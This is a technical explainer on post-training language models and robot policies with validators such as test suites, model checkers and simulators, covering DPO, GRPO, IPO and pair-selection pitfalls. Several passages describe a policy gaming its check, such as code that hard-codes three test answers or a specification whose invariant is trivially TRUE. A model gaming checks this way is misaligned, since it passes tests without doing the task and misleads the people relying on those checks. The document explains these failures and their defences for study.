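# Training AI policies on comparisons made by validators instead of a learned reward model

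## Validators, reward models and training on comparisons

A large language model first learns to predict text. Developers then train it further so that its answers are correct, useful or safe. This stage, called post-training, requires feedback on the model's output. For several years that feedback usually came from a learned reward model, a neural network that imitates people's judgments about which of two answers is better. For some tasks an ordinary program can supply the feedback instead. A test suite can run the code that a model wrote, and a proof checker can accept or reject its proof. These checks, called validators, can rank the model's attempts, and training can then make the better attempts more likely without a reward model. In robotics, a physics simulator can likewise supply the feedback instead of a reward model.

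### Policies, candidates and validators

The policy is the model or agent being trained, viewed as a rule that turns situations into behaviour. For a language model, the situation is a prompt, $x$, and the behaviour is text, $y$. The model's output is partly random, so the policy is a probability distribution. It gives the probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ that the model produces $y$ in response to $x$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. For a robot or a game-playing program, the policy turns observations into actions, and the record of one run is called a trajectory.

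A candidate is one of the things being compared. The candidates are usually two outputs for the same prompt or two trajectories on the same task, but they can also be two whole policies. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of roughly 150 checks for robot policies, defines a verifier as a function that takes a context and a candidate and returns a score. The candidate varies more than the context or the score, from a short burst of actions to an entire policy. It helps to distinguish verdicts on single outputs from verdicts on policies, which have to summarise behaviour over many tasks.

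A validator is a fixed check that passes or fails a candidate, scores it, or picks the better of two. It has not been trained on preferences for the task at hand. Many papers call it a "verifier" and its scores "verifiable rewards".

Lambert's textbook on post-training, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives a small example of a validator for code. The prompt asks for a Python function that returns the nth Fibonacci number, and three tests check that it returns 0 for 0, 1 for 1 and 55 for 10. The score is 1 if all three tests pass and 0 otherwise. Other set-ups use a graded validator, which gives partial credit for the share of tests that pass. Three tests don't fully specify the Fibonacci sequence, so a function that only stored those three answers would also score 1.

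A proof checker goes through a formal proof step by step and accepts it only if every step follows from the rules of the logic. It needs no reference answer because any valid proof will do. A physics simulator plays out a robot's actions, and a rule is then applied to the final state to check, for example, whether the block is in the bowl. Simulators can also support graded checks, using specifications described by Wan and colleagues that return a margin instead of a yes or no. If the gripper must close within 0.25 metres of the table, closing at 0.3 metres gives a negative margin, closing at 0.2 metres gives a positive one, and closing at 0.05 metres gives a larger positive one because it is further inside the limit.

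All of these are programmatic validators, made of ordinary code or a simulator. Some authors use the word more loosely. *Reward-Free Evolving Agents via Pairwise Validator* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a frozen language model that compares the outputs of two versions of an agent and picks the better one. This judge fits the definition because nobody trains it for the task. But its verdicts depend on what the language model learned in its own training, and in the paper's main experiments the judge and the agent were the same model. Arguments that hold for a compiler and a set of tests can easily fail for a judge like this.

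A learned reward model is a neural network that developers fit to preference or correctness labels and whose score serves as the reward. In language work it is often a copy of the language model with one extra layer on top that outputs a single number. It is useful because it can score anything. Lambert gives the example of a request to explain opportunity cost in economics, where the scorer has to weigh clarity, completeness and helpfulness, for which no unit test exists.

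### Training without a slope

Neural networks learn by gradient descent. The training software calculates how much the score would change if each parameter changed slightly, then adjusts every parameter in the direction that improves the score. This calculation requires every step from the parameters to the score to be a smooth function.

Gradients can't pass through a validator because it is non-differentiable, meaning that it scores an output without indicating how a small change in the output would affect the score. Suppose a Fibonacci function fails one of its three tests and the suite returns 0. If one character of the code changes, the suite will most likely still return 0, and otherwise it will return 1. There are no values in between, so there is no slope to show which character to change or in which direction. Partial credit adds intermediate scores, but the score still changes in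 jumps.

In language modelling, this mostly doesn't separate validators from reward models, even though reward models are neural networks and therefore smooth. Text consists of discrete tokens (words or pieces of words), and one token can't be changed gradually into another. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that for this reason the usual training objective is not differentiable even when the reward comes from a network, so practitioners optimize it with reinforcement learning. The standard pipeline therefore also treats the reward model as a black box.

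The way around the black box is to differentiate something else. The goal is to raise the expected score

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(x,y),$$

where $R(x,y)$ is whatever score the output $y$ receives. The parameters $\theta$ appear only in the probabilities. $R$ is just a number attached to each output, so its slope never enters:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y R(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[ R(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \big].$$

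The symbol $\nabla_\theta$ means the gradient with respect to the parameters, and $\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}$ means the average over outputs that the policy produces. The last step uses the identity $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$, which turns the sum into an average that sampling can estimate. The trainer draws some outputs, scores each one, multiplies each score by the direction in parameter space that would make that output more likely, and averages the results. In the Stanford lecture notes *Policy Gradient (REINFORCE)*, Ma stresses that the method only requires querying the reward, not knowing its formula.

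A simple example shows that sampling can give a correct estimate of the slope, on average, without looking inside the check. Suppose a policy with a single parameter $\theta$ writes a passing program with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$ and a failing one otherwise. The expected score is $p$, and its true slope with respect to $\theta$ is $p(1-p)$. When the slope is estimated by sampling, a pass occurs with probability $p$ and contributes $1 \times (1-p)$, while a fail contributes zero, so the average is also $p(1-p)$. The estimate can be very noisy, though. At $p = 0.01$, an average of 99 in 100 samples contribute zero.

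A standard way to reduce noise is to subtract a baseline from every reward. Subtracting a constant does not change the expected gradient, because $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ averages to zero over the policy's own outputs. In Ma's illustration, two equally likely rewards, 1001 and 998, multiply the opposite directions $z$ and $-z$, so the estimate is either $1001z$ or $-998z$. After subtracting 1000 from each reward, the estimate is either $z$ or $2z$.

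### The standard route through a reward model

Christiano, Leike and colleagues brought learned reward models into deep reinforcement learning in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). Researchers had learned rewards from comparisons before, but with much simpler models and tasks. In their method, a person watched two one- to two-second clips of an agent's behaviour and marked the better one. A neural network learned a reward that predicted these choices, and the agent trained on that reward while people kept adding comparisons. People needed to give feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, and about an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip.

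The same experiments include an early programmatic validator. For comparison with the human answers, Christiano and colleagues also used a synthetic oracle, which preferred whichever of two clips had the higher true reward for the task. In Atari games with sparse rewards, both clips often scored zero, and the oracle then returned a tie. The researchers found that the reward model could still learn from ties as long as they were not too common.

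To get from comparisons to a reward one needs a statistical link between the two, and nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each output has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ and that the probability of someone preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt doesn't change it.

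Fitting the reward model $r_\phi$, with its own parameters $\phi$, then means choosing $\phi$ to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. That gives the logistic loss

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l) \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[ \log \sigma\big( r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l) \big) \big].$$

$\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset of pairwise preferences, $y_w$ is the output that won the comparison, and $y_l$ is the one that lost. The loss is large when the model scores the loser above the winner, and it shrinks as the winner's score rises relative to the loser's.

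The policy then trains to maximize the learned reward minus a penalty:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[ r_\phi(x,y) \big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big( \pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \big).$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy, normally a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's own outputs, so it grows as the policy drifts from the reference. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly drift is penalized. The usual optimizer is proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how far one update can move the policy.

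This objective has an exact solution, which Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, set out compactly along with the rest of the machinery:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. With a pass-or-fail validator as the reward the formula becomes easy to read. Passing outputs gain a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$ over failing ones, and within each class the proportions stay as they were. If the reference policy passes once in a thousand tries, the ideal policy at $\beta = 0.1$ passes about 96% of the time, and at $\beta = 1$ only about 0.3%. Real training may fall well short of the ideal, since it has to find the passing outputs by sampling.

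Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. The first reason is much weaker for programmatic validators, since a test suite has no training data to stray from. Many implementations now accordingly set $\beta$ to zero, as *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) notes, and Lambert describes the same trend. The second reason still applies, whether the score comes from a reward model or a validator.

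### Two shorter routes: DPO and GRPO

Direct preference optimization (DPO) removes the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues took the exact solution above and solved it for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

$Z(x)$ is hopeless to compute for a language model, because it sums over every possible text. But Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in the difference $Z(x)$ cancels. Put the trainable policy in place of $\pi^*$, insert the result into the reward-model loss, and what comes out is a loss on the policy itself:

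$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[ \log \sigma\left( \beta \log \frac{\rho_\theta(y_w)}{\rho_\theta(y_l)} \right) \right].$$

The ratio $\rho_\theta(y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x) / \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ measures how much more likely the output $y$ has become since training began, and $\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}$ is the average over the recorded pairs. At the start the ratio is 1 for every output, so every pair has a loss of $\log 2$, about 0.69. If the policy doubles the probability of the winner and halves that of the loser, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the loss on that pair falls to about 0.63. The gradient pushes the probability of $y_w$ up and that of $y_l$ down, and pushes hardest on pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly. The loss depends only on probabilities that the model can compute and differentiate, so ordinary supervised training is enough.

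*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways of using the same preference pairs. They can train a reward model, which PPO then uses, or train the policy directly through DPO. The labels in such datasets come from human annotators, other language models or votes on web forums, and the loss is the same in each case, so a validator can supply the labels too. However, a deterministic test suite doesn't match the theory, because it ranks a given pair the same way every time, whereas Bradley–Terry describes a noisy judge who sometimes prefers the worse output. The loss on such a pair keeps falling as the gap between the two outputs widens, so it has no finite optimum, and in practice the length of training and the learning rate determine where the policy stops.

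Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) takes the policy-gradient road and uses comparison for the baseline. For each prompt the policy produces a group of $G$ outputs, which receive scores $r_1, \dots, r_G$. Output $i$ then gets the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)},$$

where std is the standard deviation of the group's scores. The advantage takes the place of the raw score in the update, for every token of the output alike. Outputs above the group's average become more likely and outputs below it less likely. PPO normally trains a further network to predict how well the policy will do from each point in the text, and the group average makes that network unnecessary.

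With pass-or-fail scores, if eight outputs in a group of 16 pass, each pass gets an advantage of $+1$ and each fail $-1$. If only one passes, it gets about $+3.9$ and each of the other fifteen gets about $-0.26$. If all sixteen pass, or all fail, every advantage is zero and the group adds nothing to the update apart from any penalty term. Dividing by the standard deviation gives a lone pass its large advantage. Lambert discusses a variant that omits this division because it gives extra weight to questions that the policy gets nearly all right or nearly all wrong.

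*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) is the best-known demonstration of this approach. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, by sampling 16 outputs per question and scoring them with fixed rules alone. A program compared mathematical answers with the known result, a compiler ran code against prepared test cases, and a format rule checked that the reasoning was between the right tags. The average score on AIME 2024, a competition mathematics exam, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek did not use neural reward models for these reasoning tasks, but it trained some on preference and safety labels for general conversation, which the later DeepSeek-R1 also had to handle.

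### Where a validator can enter

A validator can take part in this machinery in three quite different ways, and papers don't always make clear which they mean.

A validator can compare two outputs for the same prompt and label the better one $y_w$ and the other $y_l$, and DPO can then train on the pair. A frozen judge can also label pairs. *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026) used this approach without a reward model. A small model wrote eight outputs for each of 32 prompts, and a language-model judge compared 382 pairs twice each. The judge gave consistent answers on 307 pairs, of which 240 were used for training and 67 were held out for evaluation.

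A validator can also score the members of a group, as in GRPO. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) uses the simplest kind of score, a reward of 1 if the answer is equivalent to the correct one and 0 if it isn't. RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the common name for this kind of training. GRPO doesn't build pairs, but it does in effect compare each output with every other one, because the numerator of the advantage, $r_i$ minus the group mean, equals the average of $r_i - r_j$ over all members $j$ of the group.

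A validator can also compare two whole policies and decide which to keep. In the system of Liu and colleagues, the parent and child are two versions of an agent that use the same fixed language model but differ in their prompt or program. The validator sees the outputs of both on three examples, and the child enters the pool if it wins at least as many verdicts as the parent. The two versions could also be a network and a copy with slightly altered parameters. *Noisy Pairwise-Comparison Random Search for Smooth Nonconvex Optimization* (2026) covers this kind of search, which can work without policy gradients.

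Labelling data for DPO and choosing between whole policies require explicit pairs, but scoring within a group, as in GRPO, does not. If two outputs get the same verdict, DPO has no winner to train on, whereas GRPO gives both the same advantage, which can still be large if the rest of their group did better or worse.

However a validator is used in training, its advocates and advocates of learned reward models disagree about three things. The first is how dense its signal is, meaning how often it gives different scores to different candidates, or to different steps within one candidate. The second is how reproducible that signal is across runs and laboratories. The third is how far a policy overfits to what the validator measures, scoring better on the check without getting closer to the intended goal.

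## The case for ranking outputs with validators

Advocates of validators argue that if a program can already tell a good output from a bad one, a neural network trained to imitate that program can at best match it, and requires extra work. Developers have to collect labels for the network, train it, keep it in memory while the policy trains, and retrain it when the policy starts to write things unlike the labelled examples. Any mistakes the network makes also become errors in the policy's reward.

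On hard tasks, where few outputs are correct, even a reward model with a small error rate can approve more wrong outputs than correct ones. Suppose a reward model agrees with a test suite on 95% of passing programs and 95% of failing ones, and the policy writes a passing program once in a hundred tries. Out of 10,000 programs, 100 pass and the reward model approves 95 of them. The other 9,900 fail, and it approves 495 of those. So about 84% of the programs it approves are wrong, and training makes all of them more likely. Running the test suite directly avoids these errors.

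In its January 2025 report on R1, DeepSeek said it left neural reward models out of R1-Zero's training because it had found that they may suffer from reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning, and because retraining them takes extra resources and complicates the pipeline. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, by Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, notes more generally that the standard pipeline assumes a reward model fitted to one collection of outputs will stay accurate on the new outputs the policy produces later. A validator doesn't need this assumption, because it runs on whatever the policy writes.

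The argument applies only to goals that a program can check, and only to the extent that the check is good, since a policy can learn to exploit weak tests too. It also isn't a reason to turn a validator's scores into pairs, because GRPO can use the scores directly. The reasons to use pairs are mostly practical. The validator can run in a separate batch, however slow it is, and the training afterwards is ordinary supervised learning. A ranking also doesn't depend on the units of the validator's scores.

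### A precedent in machine translation

The idea is older than large language models. The translation systems of the 2000s generated many candidate translations of a sentence, scored each one by a weighted sum of numerical features, and chose the candidate with the highest score. To find good weights, developers judged the resulting translations with BLEU, a formula that counts how many short word sequences a translation shares with reference translations written by people. BLEU is a fixed program that gives no gradient, so it counts as a validator here.

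The usual tuning method, minimum error rate training (MERT), searched for weights that gave a high BLEU score, but it broke down with more than a couple of dozen features. *Tuning as Ranking* (Hopkins and May, 2011) replaced the search with comparisons between candidate translations. In its example, the candidates for the French sentence "il ne va pas" are "he goes not", with features (2, 4) and a metric score of 0.28, and "she not go", with features (6, 1) and a score of 0.12. Subtracting the second candidate's features from the first's gives (−4, 3), which is labeled "positive" because the first candidate is better. An off-the-shelf classifier then looks for weights that make the weighted sum of every positive difference greater than zero. The weights (−2, 1) work here, since they give 8 + 3 = 11.

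If the classifier uses a logistic loss, its loss is the same as the reward-model loss in the previous section, except that it fits the translation system's own score. The comparisons therefore train the system directly, without a separate reward model. DPO has the same structure as this 2011 method but adds a reference policy.

BLEU scores a whole document, so it can't rank two translations of one sentence, a difficulty that still comes up with other validators. Hopkins and May labelled their pairs with BLEU+1, a sentence-level approximation, and kept real BLEU for the final evaluation. They tested the method on translation into English from Urdu, Arabic and Chinese, with two kinds of translation system. With the basic features, it matched MERT. On Arabic, for example, the phrase-based system scored 41.1 with the ranking method and 41.2 with MERT. With thousands of features, MERT failed,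 while the ranking method did about as well as MIRA, a more complicated algorithm designed for large feature sets (41.9 against 41.7 on the same task). So pairs made from a metric could train a system as well as methods designed to optimize the metric, though these results don't show whether BLEU was a good measure of translation.

### From test results to pairs

With a language model as the policy, the procedure is a loop:

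1. Sample K outputs for each prompt from the current policy.
2. Run the validator once on each output.
3. Form pairs and drop the ties.
4. Choose which of the remaining pairs to keep, often by the margin between the two scores.
5. Train the policy on these pairs with DPO.
6. Sample again from the updated policy and repeat.

Scoring each output separately saves a lot of work. With 12 outputs, the validator runs only 12 times, while a judge that looks at two outputs at a time would have to make 66 comparisons, one for each pair.

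Suppose the policy writes four programs for one prompt, A, B, C and D, which pass 10, 7, 7 and 0 of 10 tests. If the validator reports only whether all tests pass, there are three usable pairs, with A ranked above each of the others. If it reports the number of tests passed, there are five, because only B and C tie.

| Pair | Margin (tests) | "All tests pass" | Pass count |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 3 | A wins | A wins |
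| A and C | 3 | A wins | A wins |
| A and D | 10 | A wins | A wins |
| B and C | 0 | tie | tie |
| B and D | 7 | tie | B wins |
| C and D | 7 | tie | C wins |

The strict rule gives 3 usable pairs out of 6, and the pass count gives 5. The two extra pairs also change what the policy learns. At the start of training, every DPO pair pushes the winner up and the loser down with equal strength. Under the strict rule, A gets three pushes up and B, C and D get one push down each, so the two nearly correct programs are pushed down as much as the useless one. Under the pass count, A gets three pushes up and D gets three down, while B and C each get one up and one down, which cancel.

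With the share of tests passed as the score, GRPO would give the same programs advantages of about +1.1 for A, +0.3 for B and C, and −1.6 for D. These advantages would change if B and C had each passed one test or nine, but the pairs would not, because they record only the order. Pairs are therefore robust to an arbitrary scoring scale, but they lose information when the scale is meaningful.

These methods assume that tests exist, but often nobody has written any. *DSTC* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) has a model write both the programs and the tests, so the tests may be wrong too. The method runs every program against every test. The winner is the program that passes the most tests, and it is paired with the test that the fewest other programs pass. For the loser, the method picks a test that most but not all of the programs pass, and then the worst program among those that fail it. The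 policy trains on each program joined to its test. If no valid pair exists, the method skips the prompt. Coding accuracy rose on several benchmarks for models with 15 and 33 billion parameters, so even unreliable tests can yield useful pairs when the method checks programs and tests against each other.

Many pipelines keep only the pairs with wide margins. *Tuning as Ranking* sampled 5,000 pairs of translations per sentence, discarded those whose scores differed by less than 0.05, and kept the 50 with the widest gaps, on the grounds that telling good translations from bad ones matters more than ordering similar ones. *PhysGM* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2025) goes further and keeps only the best and worst predictions. Its model predicts properties such as stiffness from a picture of an object. A simulator then animates the object with several sampled predictions, and the prediction whose video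 is closest to a reference video is preferred to the one whose video is furthest away. Training on these pairs removes the need to pass gradients through a differentiable simulator for each new scene, as some earlier methods had to.

Choosing the pairs with the widest margin can work badly, though. In *A Tale about PRO and Monsters*, Nakov, Guzmán and Vogel (2013) tuned an Arabic–English system on long sentences with Hopkins and May's method, and it scored about three BLEU points lower than with MERT. In the first round the winners were slightly longer than the losers, so the system learned to write longer translations and made them too long. By the third round the average loser was 261 words long and mostly gibberish, while the average winner was 46 words long. Gibberish gets the lowest scores, so pairs containing it had the widest margins and the method kept selecting them. As a result,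 the system learned almost nothing about the difference between a good translation and a mediocre one.

Several simple fixes worked. When Nakov and colleagues rejected pairs whose lengths differed by more than five words, the average BLEU score over three runs rose from 44.7 to 48.1, and the scores varied much less between runs. Accepting pairs at random instead of by margin gave 47.9, but random acceptance did slightly worse than the original rule on the full tuning set, where the problem hadn't arisen. The same problem plausibly exists for code. In the example above, the widest margin is between A and D, and if D failed every test because of a syntax error, the policy mostly learns from that pair to avoid syntax errors. The pairs A–B and A–C have much smaller margins, but they are the ones that compare a correct program with a nearly correct one.

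### When the winner is certain

The DPO loss has no finite optimum on a pair that the validator always ranks the same way, as the previous section mentioned. Noisy human labels largely hide this problem. To see how serious it is, write $g$ for the gap that the policy has opened up between winner and loser, $g = \log\big(\rho_\theta(y_w)/\rho_\theta(y_l)\big)$, where $\rho_\theta$ is again the factor by which an output has become more likely since training began. If a judge prefers $y_w$ with probability $p$ and $y_l$ otherwise, the average DPO loss on the pair is

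$$L(g) = -p \log \sigma(\beta g) - (1-p) \log \sigma(-\beta g).$$

Its slope is $\beta\,(\sigma(\beta g) - p)$, which is zero when $\sigma(\beta g) = p$. So the best gap is

$$g^* = \frac{1}{\beta} \log \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The best gap is $2.2/\beta$ for $p = 0.9$ and $4.6/\beta$ for $p = 0.99$. A deterministic test suite has $p = 1$, which makes the best gap infinite for any $\beta$, so the penalty for leaving the reference policy stops working.

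If the scores are used directly, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the correct gap is $1/\beta$ by the exact solution from the previous section. Converting the scores into pairs discards the size of the difference. DPO then trains on a preference that never reverses, which the Bradley–Terry model can fit only with an infinite difference in reward.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues raised this objection in 2023, and Jiang, Huang and Wei (2023) repeat it in these terms in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) reports a small synthetic experiment confirming that DPO could overfit in this way. Supporters of learned reward models can point to *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), which says that removing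 the learned reward function also removes an important source of regularization, and that this is why DPO can drift towards policies that always give the same answer.

The pull on a pair weakens as the gap $g$ grows, falling to about 1% of its starting strength when $\beta g$ reaches 5. With $\beta = 0.1$, that happens at $g = 50$. In a 500-token program, an average log-probability shift of 0.1 per token produces a gap that large, so the weakening pull is not much of a safeguard for long outputs.

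Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed a different loss, identity preference optimization (IPO). Instead of fitting rewards, it starts from the goal of maximizing the probability that the policy's output beats the output of a fixed opponent, minus a penalty with coefficient $\tau$ for leaving the reference policy. This leads to a squared error:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[ \left( g - \frac{1}{2\tau} \right)^2 \right].$$

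The gap now has a finite target, and overshooting it raises the loss as much as falling short by the same amount. Suppose the policy can set the probabilities of the four programs independently and trains on the five pairs from the pass count. The loss is then smallest when A is $0.375/\tau$ ahead of B and C, and $0.75/\tau$ ahead of D, whereas DPO has no finite solution on the same pairs. At $\tau = 0.1$, the probability of A relative to B grows by a factor of about 43, and relative to D by about 1,800. Doubling $\tau$ halves the gaps, so the penalty again limits how far the policy moves.

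*Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out that IPO gives every pair the same target, so the loss pushes too hard on pairs that differ only slightly and too little on pairs that differ a lot. The target also measures change from the reference policy, regardless of which program that policy favoured. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that a pair can therefore stay in the wrong order. If the reference policy favours the failing program by 8 units of log-probability and the target is 5, a policy that meets the target exactly still favours the failing program by 3. This matters for hard tasks, where the policy often gave the passing program a very low probability.

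A simpler remedy, label smoothing, keeps the DPO loss but computes it as if the validator erred with a small probability $\varepsilon$. The gap that minimizes the loss becomes $\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$, which is finite but can still be enormous. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the gap is 22, or a factor of about 3.5 billion. To recover the gap of $1/\beta$ that a pass worth 1 point would justify, $\varepsilon$ has to be about 0.27. That is far above the error rate of any decent test suite, so it is better to tune $\varepsilon$ as a second control on the strength of the penalty than to set it to the validator's estimated error rate.

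Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, do not change the labels. They train several policies on separate parts of the data and combine them with a worst-case rule that favours outputs on which the policies agree. In a simplified setting with a table of probabilities, they prove that this method only needs data that covers one good policy well, whereas the guarantees for DPO require data that covers all policies.

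Jiang and colleagues describe a further problem that none of these changes to the label or target addresses. The DPO and IPO losses depend only on the ratio of the winner's probability to the loser's, so multiplying both by the same number leaves the loss unchanged. The policy can even make the winner less likely, provided the loser's probability falls by a larger factor. The probability they lose may go to outputs the validator has never checked. Jiang and colleagues add a term that trains the policy on samples drawn in advance from the reference policy. Another option is to add ordinary supervised training on the winners, which one of the robotics systems built on validator pairs needed.

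### Ranking motions after a simulator has run them

Diffusion models (networks that turn random noise into data step by step) can generate human movements from a text description. These movements often look convincing as animation but fail on a robot, because the feet slide or the body would fall over. To execute them, robotics researchers use a tracker, a separate controller that follows the generated movement as closely as the simulated physics allows, though the result may differ considerably from the original.

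*PhysMoDPO* (Zhang, Muraleedharan and colleagues, 2026) trains the generator on what happens after tracking. Differentiating through the tracker and simulator would be difficult, so the method treats both as a black box. For each text prompt, the generator produces 12 motions and the tracker executes each one. The system then measures how far the executed motion departs from the requested one, how often a foot near the ground slides, and how well the motion matches the text. If the user has also specified positions for some joints, it measures the distance from those positions. One motion beats another only if it is better on every measure. The DPO pair contains the two motions as the generator produced them, because those are what it has to learn to make.

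This validator's tracker is a trained network, and so is the encoder that compares motion with text. Neither was fitted to preferences for this task, so the system still has no learned reward model in the sense used here, but it relies on learned judgments more than a compiler does.

On the task with specified joint positions, the position error fell from 0.1998 to 0.1298 over three rounds of sampling and training. Jerk, a measure of how quickly acceleration changes, fell from 115 to 62. Most of the improvement came in the first round, but resampling helped, as one would expect if old pairs reveal little about a new policy's mistakes. The gains carried over to a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with a different body and its own tracker, which suggests that the generator hadn't merely adapted to one tracker.

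Other results make DPO look less effective. When Zhang and colleagues removed the supervised term and trained on the pairs alone, the error was 0.2348, worse than before training. Supervised training on the winners alone, without DPO, reached 0.1536. By that measure, imitating the motions the validator picked was enough to get about two-thirds of the total improvement. Training on the pairs as well helped further, especially with jerk, which supervised training alone reduced only to 93. When they started with a stronger generator, already trained on varying sets of joints, the whole procedure reduced the error only from 0.0938 to 0.0923. So the large headline gain is partly due to a starting model that was poorly prepared for the task.

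### Grading formal specifications

A validator can also be a ladder of checks. TLA+ is a language in which engineers describe how a distributed system should behave, including invariants, which are properties that must hold in every state. A model checker called TLC then goes through all the reachable states of a small version of the system and looks for a violation. Spencer, Bisharat and colleagues (2026), in *TLA-Prover*, trained a 20-billion-parameter language model to write such specifications, and sorted its outputs into four tiers:

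- Bronze: the parser rejects the specification.
- Silver: it parses, but TLC rejects it or runs out of time.
- Gold: TLC checks every state and finds no violation.
- Diamond: it reaches gold, and TLC does find a violation after a program makes a small change to the invariant.

The last check, a mutation test, catches trivial invariants. Without it, a model could satisfy TLC every time by writing TRUE as the invariant. For a counter that runs from 0 to N, a meaningful invariant is that the count lies between 0 and N. If this is changed to "between 1 and N", TLC will find a violation as soon as the counter is at 0, but it can't find a violation of an invariant that is always true.

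The final model is trained in two stages, neither of which uses preference pairs, although the paper's subtitle mentions preference optimization. The first stage is supervised training on 1,053 diamond-tier examples. The second is GRPO on a repair task, in which the model receives one of its own broken specifications and gets a score for each tier it climbs: 0.1 for reaching silver, 0.3 more for gold and 0.6 more for diamond. A repair from bronze to gold therefore scores 0.4. What the paper calls 42 "broken/fixed pairs" for this stage are repair exercises, not comparisons between two outputs for DPO.

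Preference pairs appear only in a side experiment. The researchers took the model after supervised training, sampled four outputs per prompt, ranked them by tier and ran DPO on 343 pairs. On 30 held-out problems, the supervised model reached the diamond tier on 4, the DPO version on 6 and the GRPO version on 9. Spencer and colleagues attribute the difference between DPO and GRPO to the training signal, since GRPO gets new verdicts throughout training while DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs.

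That may be right, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. Luck could easily produce a gap of three problems out of 30. The two versions also trained on different tasks, as only the GRPO model practised repairs. And some of the DPO labels were meaningless, because ties are common with four outputs and four tiers, and the researchers broke them arbitrarily instead of dropping them. A fairer test would run DPO with the ties removed and with new pairs after each round.

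The experiment does show the value of the top tier. The DPO version reached gold on 7 problems but diamond on only 6, because one of its invariants was trivially true. The tiers also helped in choosing training data. Including everything at silver or above in the supervised training set quadrupled the number of examples, but the model solved only 2 problems instead of 4. These numbers are again tiny, though they are consistent with the other results. The checks also take time. One TLC run takes between 1 and 60 seconds, which limited training to about four samples per step on two graphics processors. A learned reward model would probably be faster here, so validators aren't always the more efficient choice.

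### Combining several checks

Most real goals involve more than one check, and there are several ways to get from many scores to one preference.

A weighted sum is the most familiar way to combine validators' scores. It always produces a consistent ranking, but somebody has to decide how heavily to weigh tracking error against foot sliding, and the policy will exploit badly chosen weights. In PhysMoDPO, Zhang and colleagues compared a weighted sum with their rule that the winner must be better on every measure. After one round, the position error was slightly lower with the stricter rule (0.1421) than with the weighted sum (0.1476). The stricter rule had a clearer advantage in how realistic the motions were.

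Requiring one output to beat the other on every measure avoids the need for weights but discards many pairs. If the measures were independent and never tied, the chance that one of two outputs wins on all $m$ of them would be $2^{1-m}$. With four measures that is one pair in eight, so 12 motions would yield about 8 usable pairs out of 66. Real measures tend to be correlated, which leaves more usable pairs if motions that do well on one measure usually do well on the others, and fewer if the measures conflict.

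Strict priority compares outputs on the most important check and moves to the next one only if they tie. TLA-Prover's tiers work much like this, since a specification that doesn't parse loses to one that does, whatever its other merits. The method suits coarse checks, because finely graded scores almost never tie and the later checks then have almost no influence.

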